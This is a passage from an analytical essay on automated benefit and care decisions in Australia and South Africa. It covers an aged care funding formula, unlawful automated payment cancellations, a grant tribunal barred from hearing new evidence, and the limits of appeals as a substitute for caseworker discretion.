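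People would also still disagree about what home care is for. One of the Ombudsman's two grounds for an override, that a result is clinically inappropriate, is largely about how well the formula performs. The other is that the result isn't in the person's best interests. That could be true even of a clinically appropriate result, for example if it covers someone's washing and meals but leaves her alone all week. A more accurate measure of her physical needs wouldn't help with that. The government could decide that home care doesn't cover loneliness, but it should then say so and defend the decision instead of leaving it to a formula.

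Australia plans to use a similar arrangement for some people in its National Disability Insurance Scheme, which funds support for people with permanent disabilities. An assessor would conduct a structured interview called I-CAN, and a method set in legal rules would turn the assessment into a budget. People in the scheme range from teenagers with autism to adults with spinal injuries, and they may need support for decades. The formula would therefore have to cover a wider range of circumstances than the aged care formula does, and its mistakes could affect a person for much longer.

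### When Parliament asked for discretion and the software didn't change

Another Australian system removed officials' judgement without anyone deciding that it should. The Targeted Compliance Framework penalises unemployed people who miss appointments or don't look for work as required. Parliament changed the law so that, from April 2022, officials had to consider a person's circumstances before cancelling their payments. Nobody updated the software, which kept cancelling payments automatically.

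Green Left's *Ombudsman releases scathing report on 'Robodebt 2.0'* (2025) reports 964 payment cancellations between April 2022 and July 2024, while Brookes's *Compliance tech automated unlawful payment cancellations* reports more than 1,000. The difference may be the 45 people whose payments the system cancelled under another section of the law, whom the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* mentions separately. According to Austaxpolicy's *Commonwealth Ombudsman Finds Cancellation of Income Support Payments Under Target Compliance Framework*, the Ombudsman found the cancellations under the amended section unlawful. The Ombudsman also thought they might have had a "catastrophic" effect on vulnerable people.

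This shows that writing discretion into the law achieves nothing until someone changes the process so that a case stops and waits for an official. It isn't evidence about how well scores work, because no model was predicting anything. An Australian law restoring the aged care override would need the same change to its process. iTnews' *Job seekers had payments cancelled unlawfully by gov IT system* reports that even a safeguard Parliament had explicitly required, to make sure job seekers using digital tools were treated fairly, still didn't exist more than three years later.

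The Ombudsman's second report, in December 2025, was about people's mistakes. Private employment services recommend job seekers for financial penalties, and more than half of those recommendations were later overturned, according to *Employment services are failing and need radical overhaul* (2025) by ACOSS, a national body for welfare charities. The services also weren't recording people's circumstances properly, so an official who wanted to use discretion would have had little information to base it on. The government responded with $44 million, largely to pay for human decision-makers, according to The Point's *Welfare advocates criticise federal government response to report* (2026). The money will do more good if those officials also get better records.

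### An appeal that couldn't consider new evidence

South Africa's relief grant, at first R350 a month, was for people with almost no income. They applied online, and software checked their details against government databases and their bank accounts. Anyone who received more than R624 in an account in a month was treated as having too much income, so a woman whose brother had sent her money for a funeral could be refused.

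She could appeal to a tribunal, but the regulations didn't let her submit new evidence, so she couldn't show that the money was for a funeral. The tribunal had to work from much the same data that had led to the refusal, and even a more careful reader of the bank records would have made the same mistake.

In January 2025 the High Court in Pretoria found the online-only applications, the automated checks and the ban on new evidence unconstitutional. It also criticised the low income limit and the small grant, though the government could have set both just as low if caseworkers had decided every claim. The government has appealed. The bank checks performed poorly because money coming into an account isn't always income. The ban on new evidence would have been unfair even if the checks had been much better, because any check makes some mistakes and the ban left the tribunal no way to find them.

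### Can an appeal replace judgement at the first decision?

A government could accept that its formula will sometimes be wrong and argue that appeals will correct the errors. That depends first on how many people appeal. Among people who got too little, the share whose cases are corrected equals the share who appeal times the share of those appeals in which reviewers correct the error. In the earlier example of overrides, caseworkers corrected 40% of the model's errors. If reviewers correct 80% of the errors that reach them, half of the people who got too little would have to appeal for reviews to do as well.

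In Australia, the 989 review requests amount to at most about 0.4% of completed assessments. Nobody knows how many people the tool gave too little, but just 1% of 250,000 would be 2,500 people. By early June the department had changed 132 decisions. Even if all 383 unfinished reviews had led to changes, the total would have been far below 2,500.

The people who don't appeal aren't a random sample. A man with dementia and no family may not know that his funding is too low, while someone with a determined daughter will appeal within a week. Patricia Sparrow, who runs the older people's charity COTA, told Aged Care Insite that older people shouldn't have to prove an assessment wrong. Assessors are better placed to notice a mistake because they see many cases, yet officials couldn't tell the Senate how often delegates had challenged the algorithm's result. The department could automatically review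 any case in which the assessor disagrees with the tool. This would give both the department and the independent review a list of cases in which a trained person who had met the applicant thought the tool was wrong.

Appeals have some advantages over overrides. Reviewers can't change correct results for people who never appeal, and they can specialise in difficult cases. But they rarely see errors in the claimant's favour, because hardly anyone appeals against an award that is too generous.

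Corrections also take time. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *What if the computer is wrong?* (2025) describes a visa case, not a benefit claim, but it shows how badly a correction can go even when the agency already has the information it needs. A man the report calls Mr D had won a tribunal appeal against the refusal of a protection visa. Another division of the same tribunal, which was handling his family's applications, then found that it had no power to hear his because he had already won. Someone recorded the finding without the reason, and in October 2023 a computer treated him as if he had never made a valid appeal and cancelled the visa that let him stay and work in the meantime.

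His lawyer sent the department the tribunal's decision. Officials told him to apply again, then rejected two new applications as invalid, the second because the cancellation was still in force. When he complained, officials told him in one reply that "once a decision had been made on an application it cannot be reviewed". His employer had suspended him, and the family had no income for over two months before a third application succeeded. The department didn't apologise at the time or tell him about the scheme that might compensate him, but it later accepted the Ombudsman's recommendations to do both.

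People handled Mr D's case at every stage after the computer's mistake. They had the power to check the file and correct the mistake, but they treated the computer's record as settled. A right to human review is of little use to someone whose reviewer won't question the automated result. The Ombudsman advised that agencies must be willing to consider that an automated result could be wrong, and to check it when someone raises a serious question.

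A reviewer must also be allowed to reach a different decision. South Africa's tribunal couldn't hear the evidence that would have justified a different decision. If Australia's reviewers have to apply the same formula to the same correct answers, they will get the same result, and the review can only catch typing errors. An appeal can replace a caseworker's discretion only if the reviewer has at least as much discretion as the caseworker would have had.

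Even then, it works better for some benefits than for others. If an agency wrongly refuses a small payment, it can pay the arrears, and it can avoid much of the harm of stopping a payment by continuing to pay until the person has been heard. But if a woman wins a review of her home care in June, the department can raise her budget only from then on, and it cannot provide the help she needed getting out of bed in March.
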